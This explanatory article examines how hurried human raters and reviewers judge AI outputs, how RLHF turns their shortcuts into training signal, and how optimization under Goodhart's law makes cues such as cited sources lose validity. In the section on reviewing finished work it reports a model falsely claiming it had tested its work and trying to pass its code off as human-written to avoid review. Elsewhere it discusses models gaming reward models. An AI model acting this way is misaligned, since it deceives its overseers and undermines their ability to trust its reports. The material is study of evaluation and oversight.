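# Shortcuts in human evaluation of AI outputs, and how optimized models can exploit them

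## Who judges AI outputs, and under what limits

In human evaluation of AI outputs, people rate, approve or review what an AI system writes or does. Developers train models on these judgements, and companies and individual users rely on them to decide which answers, actions and code to accept. Evaluators, who may also be called raters, annotators, reviewers or overseers, rarely have the time or knowledge to check everything. Their approval is the verdict they reach under those limits. It can differ from an output's true quality, which is how good the output would prove in a full check with no time limit. The error that matters most for safety is false approval, in which an evaluator accepts a wrong answer or a harmful action.

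### Three jobs

Most public information about evaluators concerns people who rate answers for training. A rater typically sees a prompt and two answers, and either picks the better one or scores each against written guidelines. Large developers tend to hire raters through contractors. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, employed about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google in the spring of 2025. A union organiser Fraizer interviewed estimated that Google might rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across all its contractors. Generalists at GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour, while "super raters", who usually had a master's or doctoral degree, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), people who now take such jobs include professionals facing layoffs, writers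 short of work, people with a full-time job and a side job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

Approving an agent's actions differs from rating answers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools and acting on files, websites or other systems. Before some steps, such as deleting a file or running a command, the software may stop and show a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve the action. This is usually the user who set the task, and who quite possibly started the agent in order to do something else. The user judges one proposed action before its effects have happened, rather than comparing two answers as a rater does, and refusing the action holds up the work.

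Other evaluators review finished work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells a product that scans a company's code for security flaws and suggests patches for human review. Reviewers of such work see the result and often the model's own account of how it got there, which can be false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 lists a case in which the model said it had tested its work end to end when it had not. A reviewer who trusted that statement would have approved the work based on a test that never took place. In another listed case, the model tried to attribute its code to a human to avoid a second review.

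When a user approves an action or a reviewer accepts a patch, the effect is immediate, whereas a rating used to train a model affects every answer the model gives afterward.

### How ratings become training

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys it from a statistician's point of view. A developer starts with a language model trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment, then trains it further on good answers written by people. Written answers are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness, no single answer is correct. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, so the developer collects comparisons.

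Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's reactions to answers from several models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more careful in tone. The record contains only the choice, so it doesn't show whether the person knew the answer or liked how it was written.

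The developer next trains a reward model, a second model whose job is to predict such choices. It is often a copy of a language model with the last layer replaced, so that it gives a single number, a score, for each answer. The usual assumption, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

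$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are the two scores. If they are equal, each answer has a 50% probability of being chosen. An answer that leads by one point has a probability of about 73%, and one that leads by two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers.

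In the last stage the main model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it maximizes is, on average over prompts,

$$\text{score of the answer} \; - \; \tau \times \text{distance from the earlier model}$$

where τ sets how heavily the developer penalizes drift away from the model's behaviour before this stage. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Without it, as Liu and colleagues explain, the main model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model and get no better at the task. No person needs to look at the answers written during this stage. The reward model stands in for the raters, and whatever it has learned from their choices, including any liking for a careful manner, now steers the training.

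Developers also use other methods. Direct preference optimization trains the main model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the judgements. Where a computer can check an answer, as with many mathematical problems, the developer can reward correctness directly. Human approval is therefore one of several training signals, and it matters most where no automatic check exists.

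All this treats a rater's choice as evidence of quality, but that evidence is weaker than the formula suggests. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that a preference label records someone's judgement in a particular situation and does not measure quality directly. Developers have often relied on having many judgements to even out the mistakes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's researchers, in a 2022 study, banned a few raters whose work was very poor but did not otherwise filter raters by agreement or other direct measures of label quality. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller, more closely checked set.

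Averaging ratings from many people cancels errors that fall in different directions, but not an error that most of them share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply this argument to stress. They hypothesize that if raters under strain all shift their preferences the same way, the shift survives averaging and enters the reward model, though they acknowledge that direct evidence about people who rank answers is thin. The statistical point still holds for any common habit. If most hurried raters lean toward the answer with more sources, collecting ten times as many ratings will measure that lean more precisely without removing it.

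### Minutes per judgement

Raters have described their time limits to reporters and researchers for several years. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, drew on internal documents and interviews with six contract workers, and found that raters had as little as three minutes to audit answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws. They had to make sure that answers contained no misleading information, but Google instructed them to rely on what they already knew or a "quick web search", and told them, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". In its guidelines, Google classed a wrong year for a Michael Jackson film in one sample answer as a minor mistake. The haste was therefore partly a result of Google's policy on how much checking raters should do when judging helpfulness.

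Google replied that some of the workers who were worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation, that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models", and that it had many other ways of improving accuracy. But ratings in RLHF influence a model indirectly, so the lack of a direct impact does not rule out an effect on its output. The raters said they did not know where their feedback went, which makes it hard to link any one account of working conditions to the training of any one model.

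More recent testimony comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and conducted 15 longer interviews. One worker on Google projects reported fact-checking all day, with five minutes for each task. A former worker for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, described projects that allowed about five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading two 500-word answers once takes a little over four minutes. That leaves less than one of the five minutes to check any claims, choose an answer and explain the choice.

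Pay rules can increase the time pressure. A worker for the contractor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that anyone who went over the estimated time was not paid for the extra minutes. On some Outlier projects, tasks expired at their time limit and workers lost all payment for them. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes doing similar work with timed tasks, which the tools passed to someone else when time ran out. Salomons had spent a career in which launches waited for bugs to be fixed, and found it perverse to put arbitrary limits on work that needs accuracy.

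In the survey, 69% of respondents had to meet average estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of these felt that the times were often too short for accurate work. A third said they skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason frequently every week. The survey is good evidence that such limits exist, but poor evidence of how common they are, because the organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, where people with a grievance had more reason to answer. The sample also mixes raters of AI answers with content moderators and search raters. Preference data can't show how common the limits are either, because the datasets open to analysis usually lack time on task, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, so a choice made in ten seconds can look the same as one made in ten minutes.

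Companies mostly respond to concerns about raters' working conditions by pointing to the raters' employer or to their own standards. Google told Fraizer that Hitachi employed the GlobalLogic raters and was responsible for their conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Anthropic says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and commit to safe workplace practices.

### Why more time is not the whole remedy

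As models improve, judging more of their answers requires expertise that a rater can't gain in a few extra minutes. Ten more minutes would be enough to look up the year of a film, but not for someone who has never studied chemistry to judge whether a proposed synthesis would work. AFP (2025) reported that judging answers in mathematics, chemistry or less common languages now takes more specialised knowledge, and that Outlier was advertising for experts in biology, in Malay and in computer coding in Spanish, at $30 to $50 an hour.

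Hiring experts helps only if they get the tasks that require their expertise. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 46% of respondents said they were given tasks several times a week or more for which they lacked adequate training, and only 13% said this never happened. One worker with a doctorate said that recruiters had wanted specialists in particular areas of biology, but that people with and without doctorates now did the same work. According to the survey report, Google had encouraged raters to skip specialised answers when they lacked the critical expertise, but from late 2024 it encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. An honest and careful rater can therefore give a good rating to an answer that has a clear introduction but gets the core technical content wrong.

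Volume is the other difficulty, because fully checking each item takes human time, while a model can produce more items at little extra cost. If a company doubles the time allowed for each judgement while its models produce twice as much, it needs four times as many evaluator hours to cover the same share of the output. But Fraizer reports hundreds of layoffs at GlobalLogic in the first months of 2025, and at least one remaining team learned that its workload would rise. Agents add to the load, because a single session can bring many permission prompts. Evaluators therefore have to select what to check, and must judge most outputs on part of the evidence.

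### Shortcuts and cues

A traveller in an unfamiliar town is choosing between two restaurants, one full and the other nearly empty. The traveller cannot taste the food in advance, so picks the full one. The crowd is a cue, an observable feature from which a person infers a quality that they cannot see directly. "Choose the fuller restaurant" is a shortcut, which psychologists call a heuristic, meaning a rule for judging that uses a few cues and ignores the rest of the available information. The traveller may well eat better this way than someone who read the menus or asked people in the street. The crowd is evidence of good food if local people chose the restaurant for its cooking, but not if a tour company filled it with a coach party.

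Suppose a rater has three minutes to compare two answers about the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that appeared as an example in the guidelines Alba reported on. Only one answer names a medical source, and the rater prefers that answer without opening the source. The cue is the presence of a source, and the shortcut is "prefer the answer that cites something". People who have looked up a dose are more likely to cite a source than people who are guessing, and if the same holds for models, the shortcut will pick the better answer more often than not. A cue's validity is how often it points to the better answer, and it can be measured. But a model can learn to name a source for any dose, right or wrong, and a rater who never opens the source will approve wrong doses as well as right ones.

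That leaves three questions about the people who judge AI outputs. Which shortcuts do they use? When do those shortcuts pick out the better output? When a shortcut works, what happens to it after developers train models on the approval it produces?

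## When a simple rule judges well: the theory

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied when a rule that ignores most of the information still gives the right answer. Most of their tasks have nothing to do with AI. In a typical one, people judge which of two German cities has more inhabitants. According to one view from this work, ecological rationality, a shortcut is good or bad only relative to the environment where someone uses it. The environment means the cases a person meets and how cues relate to quality in those cases.

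### Simon and Brunswik

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, objected to economic theory's assumption that a decision-maker knows every option, foresees every consequence and picks the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts his example of a chess player, who would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe to calculate the best move in full. Everyday problems are unlikely to be easier. Simon proposed that people instead satisfice, which means they set a standard in advance, consider options one at a time and take the first that meets it. A programmer satisfices when they ask a model for a function and keep the first version that runs and looks readable, without finding out whether another version would have been better.

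Simon at first thought people satisfice because they lack the ability to do better. In 1956 he added that some environments are structured so that a creature with limited abilities can choose by simpler means and lose little. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, treat this idea as the starting point of their field. Simon later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the person's abilities as the other.

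Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception, described judgment in a similar way. In his lens model, cues stand like a lens between the judge and the thing judged, and some cues are more informative than others. A rater might judge whether an answer about a drug dose is correct, for example, using its length, its tone and the sources it names as cues.

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond and colleagues later put the model into mathematical form. They described the truth as one weighted sum of the cues and the person's judgement as another, each with some error. If the errors on the two sides are unrelated, then

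$$\text{achievement} = \text{predictability} \times \text{matching} \times \text{consistency}$$

Achievement is the correlation between judgements and the truth. Predictability is how closely the best weighted sum of cues tracks the truth, matching is how well the judge's weights agree with the best ones, and consistency is how steadily the judge applies those weights. For a rater with values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, multiplying the three gives an achievement of about 0.50. Perfect consistency would raise that to 0.72, and perfect matching as well would raise it to 0.8, the most that a weighted sum of these cues allows. Training raters can improve matching and consistency, but raising predictability requires better cues.

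### How far a cue deserves trust

In the 1990s the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators began to write shortcuts down as exact procedures that a computer could run. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, started from the validity of a cue. Take all the pairs in which the cue favours one option over the other. Let R be the number of pairs in which the favoured option really is better, and W the number in which it is worse. Then

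$$\text{validity} = \frac{R}{R + W}$$

Suppose a developer fully checks 200 pairs of coding answers. In 100 pairs, both answers pass the tests or both fail, so the developer can't use the tests to choose between them, and the calculation leaves these pairs out. In the other 100, only one answer passes, and it is the better answer 85 times. The validity of "passes the tests" is 85/(85 + 15), or 0.85. A cue with a validity of 0.50 is no better than chance.

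A cue can have high validity and still rarely be useful. In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's data on German cities, being the national capital had a validity of 1.00, since the capital was also the largest city, but it distinguished between the two cities in only 2% of pairs. Having a football team in the top league had a lower validity, 0.87, but distinguished between them in 30% of pairs.

### Take-the-best, tallying and trees

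The best-known rule from this research is take-the-best, which has three steps:

1. Search: look at the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop: end the search at the first cue on which the two options differ.
3. Decide: choose the option which that cue favours. If no cue separates the options, guess.

A judge who uses tallying counts the cues that favour each option, giving every cue the same weight regardless of its validity, and chooses the option with the higher count. Take-the-best instead ignores all the cues after the deciding one.

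Suppose a programmer asks two models for code that converts times between time zones and for an explanation of the daylight saving rules. The programmer then compares the answers on three cues.

| Cue | Validity | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code passes the tests | 0.85 | yes | no |
| The linked source supports the explanation | 0.80 | no | yes |
| The answer is the longer one | 0.55 | no | yes |

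With take-the-best, the programmer sees that only A passes the tests and chooses it without opening a source. With tallying, the programmer chooses B, which wins by two cues to one. If A's source had supported its explanation and B's had not, the programmer would have chosen A under either rule.

The better choice depends on the combined strength of the cues. Suppose that neither answer starts with an advantage and that each cue errs independently of the others. The tests then give odds of 85 to 15, or 5.67 to 1, for A. The source gives odds of 4 to 1 for B, and length gives 1.22 to 1. Because the cues are independent, their odds multiply, so B's two cues together give 4.89 to 1. A therefore has about a 54% chance of being the better answer. If length had a validity of 0.60, B's cues would give 6 to 1, and tallying would make the better choice.

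*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) cites a general result of this kind. No method can beat take-the-best if the cues are independent and each cue's log odds are greater than the sum of the log odds of all the less valid cues. The three validities in the table meet this condition.

Take-the-best requires a judge to know which cues are most valid, whereas tallying requires only knowing which way each cue points. For people new to a task, Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a compromise in which the judge looks up cues until two favour the same option, then chooses that option. This works well when the judge knows little about how valid the cues are and the cues are easy to look up.

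Fast-and-frugal trees classify single cases rather than comparing pairs. They ask a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and at least one answer to each question leads straight to a decision. *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) opens with such a tree for heart attack patients. The tree classifies a patient as high risk if their lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours was no higher than 91. If it was higher, patients no older than 62.5 are classified as low risk. Older patients are classified as high risk if they have sinus tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm, and low risk if they don't. The tree classified patients more accurately than some statistical methods that used up to 19 variables. It is simple to use, but finding the right questions and thresholds took a good deal of computation.

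A user could screen an agent's permission prompts the same way, by refusing any command that deletes files outside the project, approving any that only reads files inside it, and studying the rest. Whether such a tree would be safe depends on which commands the agent proposes.

### Why ignoring information can improve prediction

Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with different amounts of knowledge about the 83 German cities that had more than 100,000 inhabitants. Each simulated person inferred which city was larger in all 3,403 possible pairs. They compared take-the-best with other methods, including multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the weighted sum of cues that best fits a set of known cases. Averaged over all levels of knowledge, take-the-best was right in 65.8% of the pairs, regression in 65.7% and tallying in 65.6%. A person using take-the-best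 looked up an average of 5.9 out of 20 possible pieces of information.

Part of this success came from one strong cue, whether the simulated people had heard of a city. A recognized city was larger than an unrecognized one about 80% of the time. Two other linear rules, which let negative evidence about a city outweigh recognition, were right in only about 62% of the pairs. The difference disappeared when the simulation applied recognition first in both rules.

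The city study mostly tested the rules on cases whose answers had already gone into the calculation. A harder test is to estimate the validities or weights on some cases and apply them to new ones. Todd and Gigerenzer report such a test on 20 data sets, including one on high school dropout rates. The averages were as follows.

| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
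|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known cases best but predicted the new ones worst. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain how this can happen using London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of varying flexibility to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves came closer to the 30 sampled points, but a fairly simple curve predicted the other days best. The most flexible curves predicted poorly because they bent to follow accidents of the sample, such as an unusually warm day in a cold week.

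Statisticians divide the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

$$\text{total error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Imagine a hundred developers who each use their own small sample of fully checked answers to work out a rule for judging new ones. Bias is the distance between their average prediction and the truth. Variance is how widely the individual developers' predictions scatter around that average. Noise is the variation that no rule could predict. A rule with few adjustable parts may be somewhat wrong on average, but it changes little from sample to sample. If the sample is small, such a rule can reduce variance by more than it adds bias.

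Take-the-best reduces variance by ignoring how the cues depend on one another. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested this with a more careful version that recalculated each cue's validity using only the pairs that earlier cues had left undecided. It did worse on new pairs of cities. The bias-variance formula applies to squared errors in estimating a quantity. Bias and variance combine differently for choices that are either right or wrong, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so the formula explains the result for paired choices only loosely.

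Researchers dispute how far the advantage extends. In *Fast, frugal, and rational*, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other learning methods on the city task. Take-the-best matched or beat the other methods when they had all learned from up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind when they had learned from more. Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that the test included cities the methods had already learned from. When Brighton tested only on new cities, take-the-best beat the other methods at every sample size. Brighton advocates simple rules, but the correction seems fair because it is standard practice to keep learning cases and test cases apart.

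All these contests gave every method the same cues and didn't allow looking up the answer, such as the population of Hamburg, which would have beaten every rule. The results therefore suggest that a rater who has only surface cues may lose little by using two of them instead of eight, but not that judging by cues is as good as opening the source or working through the proof.

### Where the advantage holds

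Take-the-best does well when the most valid cue carries much more weight than the rest. Dusi (2024), in *Reliabilist epistemology meets bounded rationality*, gives the weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 as an example. The last three add up to less than 1, so they can never overturn the first, and a judge who adds up all the weights will make the same choice as one who stops at the first difference. If the weights are nearly equal, stopping early ignores evidence that could have changed the choice, and weighing all the cues usually works better.

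Correlation between cues also helps. If the answers that cite good sources are mostly the long and carefully worded ones too, a rater who has checked the sources learns little more from the length and wording. Gigerenzer and Brighton show that without such overlap, even steeply unequal weights don't guarantee success. In an artificial environment with such weights and uncorrelated cues, take-the-best had no bias but still lost to its more careful version because its variance was higher.

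How well a simple rule does also depends on how many cases the judge can learn from. A new reviewer who has seen the true outcome of 20 patches has too little experience to estimate the weights of eight cues and all the connections between them. A company with thousands of fully checked patches may have enough, so the case for a simple rule is weaker there. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite early work that found tallying successful when the cues were correlated, when even the best weighted sum explained no more than half of the variation in the outcome, and when there were ten cases or fewer for each cue.

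These structures seem to be common. *Ecological rationality and economics* (Ortmann and Spiliopoulos, 2023) cites a 2013 study by Şimşek of 51 real data sets. The study found that in the median data set, a rule that decides by the first difference did as well as multiple regression in about 90% of cases. It predates chatbots, so the figure may not hold for AI outputs.

The remaining condition is a stable environment. Todd and Gigerenzer argue that simple rules can withstand some change because strong relationships tend to last longer than weak ones. April reliably brings showers to northern places, but May flowers also depend on temperature, seeds and insects, which vary more. A rule that relies on the strongest cue will therefore often stay accurate longer than one that is also fitted to many weak cues. But the cue must stay connected to the truth. A football club can remain a useful cue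 to a town's population because towns don't acquire clubs to influence people's guesses. A developer who trains a model on approval, however, rewards whatever cues the raters used, which can make those cues less valid.

### What people do when time is short

Experiments on time pressure suggest that people often use these simple rules in practice. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988) recorded which pieces of information people opened on a computer screen while choosing between gambles. Under time pressure, people worked faster and focused more on the most important information. They also moved towards comparing all the options on one feature at a time, instead of evaluating each option in full.

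The same researchers' computer simulations suggest that this is sensible. When time ran out early, several simple rules chose better than an unfinished weighing of all the evidence. Someone who assesses every feature of the first option may never reach the second, but comparing both on the most important feature gives at least one reason for choosing. Rieskamp and Hoffrage later found a similar shift in inferences about companies. Under high time pressure, a rule much like take-the-best best described most people's choices, and with more time people tended to use more of the information.

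Experienced people sometimes perform better with less time. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite experiments in which experienced handball players made better decisions when they had less time, and expert golfers, unlike novices, putted better when they had only three seconds. Expert golfers have made thousands of putts and seen right away whether each one went in. A rater who never learns whether an approved answer was correct gets no such feedback, and may become quicker and more confident while relying on a poor cue.

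The experiments also don't show that people under pressure pick the most valid cue. The researchers gave participants a table of relevant facts. A real answer also has features that are easy to see but are poor guides to its quality, such as its layout, and a hurried rater who decides by layout is still following a one-reason rule.

### Are shortcuts errors?

Most people who have heard of heuristics know them from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who from the 1970s used experiments to show that shortcuts lead to systematic mistakes. In one of their problems, 85% of a city's taxis are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness to a night-time accident says that the taxi was Blue, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. When asked how likely it was that the taxi was Blue, people typically answered 80%, because they relied on the witness's accuracy and neglected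 how rare Blue taxis were. Out of 100 taxis, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue ones Blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 Green ones Blue, so the probability is 12/29, or about 41%.

In this tradition, a judgement that breaks a rule of logic or probability is an error. Researchers in Gigerenzer's tradition instead ask how often a way of judging gives the right answer in the situations where people use it. By that standard, a simple rule can ignore relevant evidence and still be good, and a single wrong answer is only weak evidence against it.

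Gigerenzer's side also questioned the experiments. In the Linda problem, people read a description of a woman and often rate it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when an experimenter asked which was more frequent instead of which was more probable, the share of people who made this mistake fell from 77% to 27%. In another problem, people stopped neglecting the base rate once they had drawn the descriptions from an urn themselves and could see that the draw was random. So some of the errors depended on wording and presentation. But 27% of people still made the mistake with the frequency wording, and evaluators cannot count on being asked questions in the most helpful form.

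Kahneman and Tversky called part of the dispute a matter of terminology, and both sides accept that heuristics have biases. But they disagree about what counts as an explanation. Kahneman and Tversky explained many errors by "representativeness", meaning that people judge probability by similarity. Gigerenzer and Brighton object that psychologists have used this word to explain both why gamblers expect a run of red to end and why basketball fans expect a run of hits to continue. No test can refute a label that fits opposite predictions, whereas take-the-best makes a definite prediction for every pair. Kahneman and Tversky replied that researchers can measure representativeness in experiments, so they don't need to define it in advance.

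Take-the-best requires the judge to know the order of the cues before starting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that counts of how few cues the rule needs leave out the work of finding that order. According to the same entry, it is also doubtful that the rule does away with the standards of consistency, since a ranking of cues already presupposes them.

People who judge AI outputs need both standards, accuracy and consistency. Accuracy is the obvious measure of a shortcut when someone can establish an output's true quality. When nobody can, inconsistency is still a sign of error. A rater who prefers answer A on Monday and answer B on Friday, under the same instructions, has been wrong at least once. Consistency alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because a rater who always picks the longer answer is also perfectly consistent.

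Accuracy can also mislead, because it weights every mistake equally. A user who approves 99 harmless commands and one that wipes a database has been right 99% of the time. Dusi's definition of ecological rationality allows for this, because it compares methods in a given environment by some criterion, which can be how much harm the mistakes cause.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised a further objection, which matters for any judge whose subject can adapt. Sterelny argued that simple rules do well where nothing in the environment competes with the judge or responds to the judge's methods: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." Hertwig and colleagues answer that opponents' behaviour is especially uncertain, and that uncertainty favours simple rules. They cite a computer tournament in which two of them, Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, pitted ten strategies, from very simple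 to highly complex, against each other in 969 environments. But the players followed fixed strategies in one-off games, so none could learn over many rounds which signs an opponent trusted and then produce those signs.

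## What optimization does to a cue: the theory

Unlike that tournament, training on approval makes outputs like the approved ones more common. The signs that evaluators relied on to judge quality therefore become more common too, whether or not quality improves.

An answer's learned reward, the score a reward model gives it, can differ from its true quality for two reasons. The raters' shortcuts can fail, so that their approval doesn't match the answer's quality, and the reward model can mispredict their approval, for instance on a kind of answer they never saw. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a reward misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from what the developer really wants. By that standard, nearly every reward is misspecified before training starts, but the misspecification often does little harm until training begins to optimize for high scores.

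In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (both quoted in El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*). Applied to evaluators, Goodhart's law means that approval that tracks quality well may stop doing so once someone trains a model on it.

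### A cue before and after training

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct. It names a source in 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. A hurried evaluator approves every answer that names a source and rejects the rest. The developer then trains the model on these verdicts until it names a source in 95% of its answers, right or wrong, without becoming any more accurate.

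| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 600 |
| Correct answers with a source | 480 | 570 |
| Wrong answers with a source (false approvals) | 120 | 380 |
| All approvals | 600 | 950 |
| Share of approved answers that are correct | 80% | 60% |

Approvals rise by more than half, although the model gets no more questions right. False approvals more than triple. An approved answer is now correct 60% of the time, the same as an answer picked at random, so the cue no longer helps identify correct answers. In pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the cue's validity falls from 0.90 to 0.50, and the share of pairs it separates falls from 62% to 9.5%.

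An evaluator who learned from experience that sourced answers are right four times in five was correct at the time, and applies the same rule throughout optimization. A developer who watches only the approval rate will conclude that the model has improved. To find out whether it has, somebody has to check a random sample of answers without relying on the cue.

The example holds the number of correct answers fixed, but training can also raise it. Even if the model becomes much better, its evaluators can approve more wrong answers than before. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 answers are now correct. An approved answer is still right 80% of the time, but only because 80% of all answers are right, so the cue still doesn't help the evaluator tell right answers from wrong ones. False approvals rise from 120 to 190, and they fall below 120 only when at least 874 answers are correct.

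### When quality rises with the score

Selecting by an imperfect measure often helps at first. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how it later goes wrong. A model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a flashy one 2% of the time. The reward mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature that the flashy answer has in abundance. The good answer has an acceptability of 0.9 and a reward of 0.62, the mediocre one 0.6 and 0.48, and the flashy one 0.4 and 0.64. The reward therefore ranks the two common answers correctly but puts the worst answer on top.

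Now let a developer draw several answers at random and keep the one with the highest reward. The averages follow from the numbers just given:

| Answers drawn | Average reward of the answer kept | Average true acceptability | Chance of keeping the flashy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 87% |

The first few draws mostly help the developer avoid the mediocre answer, while further draws mostly turn up the flashy one. The reward rises throughout, so it doesn't show when quality starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found this pattern in experiments, although *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that they used another model, in place of human judgement, as their standard of true quality.

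Whether the downturn comes at all depends on the discrepancy, meaning the measure minus the true quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work through a case where quality and discrepancy both follow a bell curve centred on zero, and quality varies more. If the two are also independent, the average quality of outputs that score above a high threshold m is roughly

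$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of discrepancy}} \times m$$

If real quality has a variance of 3 and the score's error has a variance of 1, each extra point on the threshold raises average real quality by about 0.75 points. Among the top scorers, the correlation between score and quality shrinks towards zero, so the score is a poor way to rank them. But their average quality keeps rising with the threshold, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call this version of Goodhart's law benign.

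The results are worse when the discrepancy has a thick tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. An enormous score is then more likely to come from an enormous discrepancy than from outstanding quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further gains nothing, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be with such a discrepancy. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top half may be counterproductive. Safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a case in which low-quality items tend to have the largest discrepancies and maximizing the measure drives quality to its minimum.

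Nobody has established which case describes language models' answers, and Majka and El-Mhamdi ask for studies of the tails in real applications. The practical question is whether some rare outputs look far better than they are, and whether training can reach them. A more capable model can presumably reach more of them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar result for a formal model. In that model, an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can use an imperfect reward to improve on present performance, but a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes such a reward causes catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of detail about what people want.

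Optimization has succeeded most clearly where the score is based on something other than an impression. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) review training in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This training has substantially improved reasoning in both fields. For creative writing or long agent tasks, developers fall back on reward models and model judges. Yang and colleagues warn that such feedback is easier to exploit the less it depends on independent evidence.

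### What it costs to fake a cue

Economists have studied a similar problem in hiring, where applicants choose what employers see. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) distinguished indices, which applicants can't change, from signals, which they can. He argued that a signal is informative to employers only if it takes more money or effort for less able people to acquire.

In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. A given amount of education, y, costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2, in money and effort together. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − y*, and stays away if that is less than 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y*/2, and goes ahead if that is more than 1. Education therefore separates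 the two groups when

$$1 < y^* < 2$$

At y* = 1.5, the less productive worker would net only 0.5 by studying, so they do better to take the wage of 1. The more productive worker nets 1.25 by studying, so education works as a signal even though it makes nobody more productive in this example. At y* = 0.5, both kinds of worker study, and the employer can't use education to tell them apart.

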